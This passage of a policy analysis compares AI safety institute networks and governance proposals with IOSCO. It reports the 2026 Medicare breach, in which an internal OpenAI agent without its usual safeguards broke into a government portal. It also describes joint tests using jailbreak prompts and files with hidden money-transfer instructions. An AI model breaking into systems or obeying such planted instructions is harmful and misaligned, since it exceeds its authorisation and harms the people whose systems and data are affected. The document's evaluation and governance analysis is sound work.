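Certified countries would refuse imports of products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to the others. If every member's law already contained the restrictions, punishment would be the default, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. However, the departure of one large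 market could lead others to drop the requirement.

No treaty would be necessary, because countries would enforce the standards through their own trade laws. The organisation could be a UN agency, a public-private partnership or an independent non-profit like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names. To keep the leading AI countries involved, it could reserve board seats for them, as the IAEA does for countries with advanced nuclear technology.

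Trager and colleagues see several problems with their own plan:

- **Rivalry.** The major powers broadly agree on what they want from aviation safety and from limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. Their interests in AI differ more, and some might use the organisation to learn about rivals' most advanced companies.
- **Secrecy.** Leaving inspections to national regulators keeps foreign officials away from developers' secrets. But some standards are hard to write without knowing those secrets, and states will sometimes refuse to share them.
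- **Trade law.** World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that are necessary for safety. Trager and colleagues think that theirs would probably qualify if they followed agreed international standards, but this depends on whether the restrictions reduced the risk and whether a milder measure would do.
- **Software.** Officials can control physical goods more easily than software, so export controls would have to adapt.

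The last problem is probably worse than they suggest, especially for imports. An airport can turn away an aircraft, but anyone can download an openly released model, and a manufacturer may use AI at many points that customs officers will never see. If inspections stay national, the certifier would also have to rely heavily on a government's account of its own companies, a drawback they do not dwell on.

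Market pressure may also be weakest on the United States and China, where most frontier AI comes from. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, cite an estimate of $763 billion for total American investment in AI, against $97 billion for China. Countries that shut out American AI would lose many of the best products, so the United States would have little to fear from them. China, for its part, might hesitate to join because it could meet every standard and still not get chips. Trager and colleagues accept that certification would not guarantee access to them, because exporting countries also consider other factors. The scheme looks more useful for stopping small countries from becoming havens for careless developers than for restraining the United States and China.

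The four proposals compare with IOSCO as follows:

| Body | Members | Legal basis | What it checks | If a country falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOSCO | Securities regulators | Non-binding principles and memoranda | Applicants' legal powers; how members apply selected principles | Loss of votes and posts for non-signatories; public notice or suspension for signatories that stop cooperating |
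| Informal AI organisation | Governments, with companies and academics | Informal agreement and soft law | Nothing at first | No penalty at first |
| Coordinated supervision of language models | Existing supervisors in several fields | Each agency's existing powers | No checks on countries | No penalty |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Governments, possibly with companies and civil society | Left open | Possibly compliance, through anything from self-reports to inspections | Possible loss of access to technology, computing power or markets |
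| Jurisdictional certification | States, with outside experts on the board | National trade laws; no treaty needed | Each country's rules and its ability to enforce them | Loss of certification and limits on trade, with help to improve |

### One agency or many networks

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever have called for a stronger central body than any of these, similar to the IAEA, to regulate the most advanced AI. Under such proposals, international inspectors would check AI developers directly and could refer violations to the UN Security Council.

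The case for such a body is strongest where countries gain from cheating and a single violation could do enormous harm. A government that suspects its rival of secretly training a dangerous model will not trust assurances from the rival's own regulator. But Trager and colleagues point out that inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the most powerful countries. Some of these countries can veto action by the UN Security Council, which is also slow and highly political.

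Kerry and colleagues reject centralisation more broadly because they think no single body could understand AI well enough, or react fast enough, to govern it alone. They prefer a "network of networks" in which governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers work in many overlapping groups. If one group fails, others can carry on, and different approaches serve as natural experiments. Like-minded countries can also cooperate closely without waiting for everyone else to agree.

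One proposal takes the internet as its model because it works without a central governing body. The proposal acknowledges that the internet also spread harmful material and that its engineers had to add security and privacy protections afterwards. Another problem with the comparison is that internet traffic routes around blockages. This helps people share information, but the equivalent in regulation would be less welcome, since a developer facing a strict regulator might move to a country with laxer rules.

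Erdélyi and Goldsmith consider duplication wasteful and wanted one body to divide up the work. They had seen AI policy groups with unclear aims produce little and lose their members' enthusiasm. Their proposed body would still have been informal, so a central organisation need not be powerful. Trager and colleagues also combine the two approaches, with many national bodies enforcing a single set of standards.

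Much of the disagreement fades when each job is considered separately. Several groups can study risks or compare methods for testing models at the same time, and some duplication may catch mistakes. Limits on what developers may build are different, because a single country that ignores them can endanger all the others. Kerry and colleagues come close to accepting this for military AI, where they think no wider agreement is possible until the United States and China agree with each other.

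## The network of AI safety institutes compared with IOSCO

Governments already have a network of AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. Most of these institutes have no power over the companies that build the models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network to carry it out. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become members in their own right. Kenya did join, along with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

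The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes them as technical organisations and lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on matters such as interpreting tests, and helping other countries take part. The members plan to share research and test results only "as appropriate", so none has committed to sharing anything specific.

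In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

The network still had the same ten members in July 2026, when it met in Seoul again and completed its first full guidance document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the document is for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. The members plan to write next about AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks.

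### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint tests, meant mainly to improve testing methods rather than to judge particular models. In the pilot, late in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same public sets of questions. On school maths problems, Singapore first reported a score of 89.9%, while Britain and the United States reported about 95% and 96%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* traces the gap to different limits on the length of answers and different ways of extracting the final number. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the teams fixed these differences. On a reading test, the American institute put more effort into its instructions to the model and reported a score of 82.7, against Britain's 73.3. A regulator therefore cannot rely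 on a foreign regulator's result without knowing exactly how it was obtained.

Singapore led the second test early in 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried them on Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. Another language model graded the answers, but people still had to check its grades, especially in subtle cases.

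The third test, published in July 2025, covered agents. Singapore led a part in which two unnamed models worked with simulated tools in nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were innocent but included a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one. These figures somewhat exaggerate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or misusing a tool. The two models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity, in which it, Australia and the EU AI Office varied the settings of two models to see how this affected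 their hacking ability.

Members did not contribute equally. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the documented role of each institute and found that those leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third test, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the three. There is no record that Canada did either, so money alone does not explain the pattern. Automated grading of agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya could best spot the errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the grading tools. Slaughter's critics similarly complained that rich countries dominated networks.

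The United States took no part in the third test, and Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise. But smaller groups have continued testing together. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a test that Singapore carried out with South Korea.

### Which differences from IOSCO could time remove?

| | IOSCO | Institutes' network | Could time remove the difference? |
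|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Signatories can compel people to provide evidence | Most members have no power over developers | Yes, if legislatures act |
| Admission | Experts check an applicant's powers before it signs the memorandum | No formal test at the start | Yes |
| Secretariat | About 30 staff in Madrid | Britain coordinates | Yes |
| Shared standards | Principles for regulating a market | Guidance on running tests | Partly |
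| Confidential information | Detailed terms for requests, use and refusal | Sharing "as appropriate" | Partly |
| Review of members | Self-assessments and thematic reviews | No published reviews | Yes, once members make commitments |

The network of AI safety institutes lacks formal mechanisms mostly because it is young. IOSCO adopted its principles 15 years after it opened to regulators worldwide, and its multilateral memorandum four years after that. The institutes' network has moved quickly by comparison, producing guidance and three joint tests in the two years since its first meeting.

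Shared standards are harder to write for AI than for securities. IOSCO's principles describe what a regulator should be able to do, and they can stay the same while financial products change. Advice on how to test a language model may be out of date within a year or two. Securities regulators also broadly agree on what fraud is, while governments have not agreed on how much risk from an AI model is acceptable. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) argues that the network should not take up that question, because it is a matter of values more than evidence.

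Confidentiality is the other lasting difficulty. A broker's trading records interest mainly the people involved in a case, whereas a technique for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities is useful to anyone who wants to use them, including a rival government. This difficulty applies only to some information. Members can share testing software or a common definition of an AI incident at little risk, and the records of a single incident may often be closer in sensitivity to a broker's records than to a weapons secret.

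### Who can compel a frontier developer?

An IOSCO signatory promises to use its legal powers on behalf of a foreign regulator. An institute without such powers can only pass on what the developer has already given it or ask the developer for evidence, and it cannot do anything more if the developer refuses.

Sharing test results could even cause the institute to lose its own access. In their 2024 paper, Adan and colleagues point out that companies may be less willing to sign voluntary testing agreements if they expect the institute to share the results with others. A securities regulator faces less of this risk because brokers must answer its questions even if they object to its sharing the answers.

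The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of any member of the network. The EU's AI Act requires developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

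The Act also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, which is part of what an IOSCO-style memorandum would require. But the Commission can demand information only to check compliance with the Act, whereas an IOSCO signatory must be able to collect evidence solely for a foreign regulator's case.

South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives the science ministry, rather than the Korean institute, the power to investigate companies. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000. China's internet regulator can inspect companies that offer generative AI to the public and require them to explain their training data and algorithms, but China is not in the network.

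In the United States, where most of the leading developers are, the states impose the strongest duties. California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours.

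Federal AI testing in the United States is still voluntary. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that, as of August, the government had not disclosed the framework or its testing metrics. By November, the US testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026).

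### The Medicare breach

A breach in Australia shows these gaps in practice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

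OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

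The Australian government has since accepted 18 recommendations from an official review. One is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government also plans a regulator to enforce standards on every frontier AI company operating in the country, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026).

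Nobody has written an IOSCO-style memorandum for AI, so its effect on this case can only be a matter of analysis. Suppose that Australia already had its regulator, and that the regulator and an American counterpart had both signed one. Once it knew of the breach, the Australian regulator could have asked for:

- the agent's instructions and a full log of its actions
- copies of the data it took
- records of which safeguards OpenAI had removed
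- the findings of OpenAI's August review
- statements from the staff who decided when to tell Australia

It could also have asked about other targets, since *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the breach might have compromised three more government systems. OpenAI had voluntarily offered a briefing and supporting evidence, so the memorandum would have been useful mainly for letting Australia check that the company's account was complete.

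In reality the request would have stopped in the United States, because no federal AI regulator could have compelled OpenAI to answer. The US testing centre could only have passed the questions on. California would probably have been little help. Its law mostly defines a critical safety incident by deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and it lets state and federal bodies receive the reports, but not foreign regulators. The EU AI Office could have demanded documents only if the breach raised a question under European law, which is doubtful because OpenAI was using the agent internally.

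Australian police could instead have used a treaty to ask the US Justice Department to gather evidence for a criminal investigation. But they would have needed to suspect a crime. Hacking offences usually require intent, and OpenAI has said the breach was unintentional. The Australian review also recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which could make such cases easier to bring.

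Even an American regulator with full powers might have refused to share the logs. They could reveal what an unreleased model can do, and the United States could treat that as a matter of essential national interest, much as China long withheld audit papers from American investigators.

Even a memorandum that worked perfectly would have done little to shorten the delay, because Australia could not ask about a breach it had not heard of. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach and at least another 29 to send the email. Australia would have learned of the breach nearly four weeks earlier if OpenAI had been required to tell the affected government within 72 hours of discovery. IOSCO's memorandum encourages signatories to volunteer useful information, but an American regulator could have shared only what it knew, so it too would have needed a law requiring OpenAI to report the breach.

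### Proposals for a stronger network

In 2024, Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members, with votes and access to all shared resources. Countries at an earlier stage would be associates, and companies, universities and other governments could be observers. This would let the network grow without giving every participant full access. CSIS went further and suggested giving members influence in proportion to what they contribute.

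The objection is that such a system rewards the countries already ahead. The later study of the joint tests suggests this is a real danger, since even full members can end up translating and checking work that others control. It recommends that each participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. That seems a better remedy than votes alone, though it would cost more and slow the work.

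With a permanent secretariat, the network would not have to depend on whichever institute has staff available. The 2024 proposal gave permanent places to Britain and the United States and rotated the others. The American place now looks like a mistake, because by the end of 2025 the United States had not taken part in a joint test and Britain had become coordinator. A small neutral staff, like IOSCO's, would be safer. Members might object to the expense. They might also fear that the secretariat would gain power of its own, but IOSCO's secretariat has not displaced its members.

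Mutual recognition of evaluations would be more ambitious. If one institute had tested a model properly, the others would accept the result, and the developer would not have to repeat similar tests in ten places. The pilot showed how much competent teams' results can differ, so members would first need common methods and some way to check one another's work. They would also have to publish enough detail for others to judge a test, which the current American framework does not do. Recognition would achieve little in countries where no law requires testing. It could still save effort on routine questions, provided each country kept the right to run its own tests on local languages and threats.

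National security limits all these proposals. Tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may involve classified information, and Adan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that only institutes with existing intelligence ties should share the methods. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States have such ties through the Five Eyes alliance, but the other six members could be excluded from some of the most important results. A possible compromise is to share a conclusion, such as whether a model crossed an agreed danger threshold, without the method behind it, though the other members would have to take the conclusion on trust.

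China is the most important country outside the network. Its developers make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, and a common approach to testing will have obvious gaps if China is not involved. In February 2025, Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the safety institutes. The arguments against admitting China are that testing methods could help a rival build stronger systems, that the United States would probably object, and that existing members might speak less freely. Adan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that China could be an associate, or that individual Chinese researchers and laboratories could be observers.

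The security objection is weak for much of what the network does. Its guidance is public, and the first two joint tests used only models that anyone could download, so Chinese experts could have taken part without learning any developer's secrets. The objection is much stronger for information about unreleased models, but the 2024 proposal described this information as too sensitive even for some of the network's core members.
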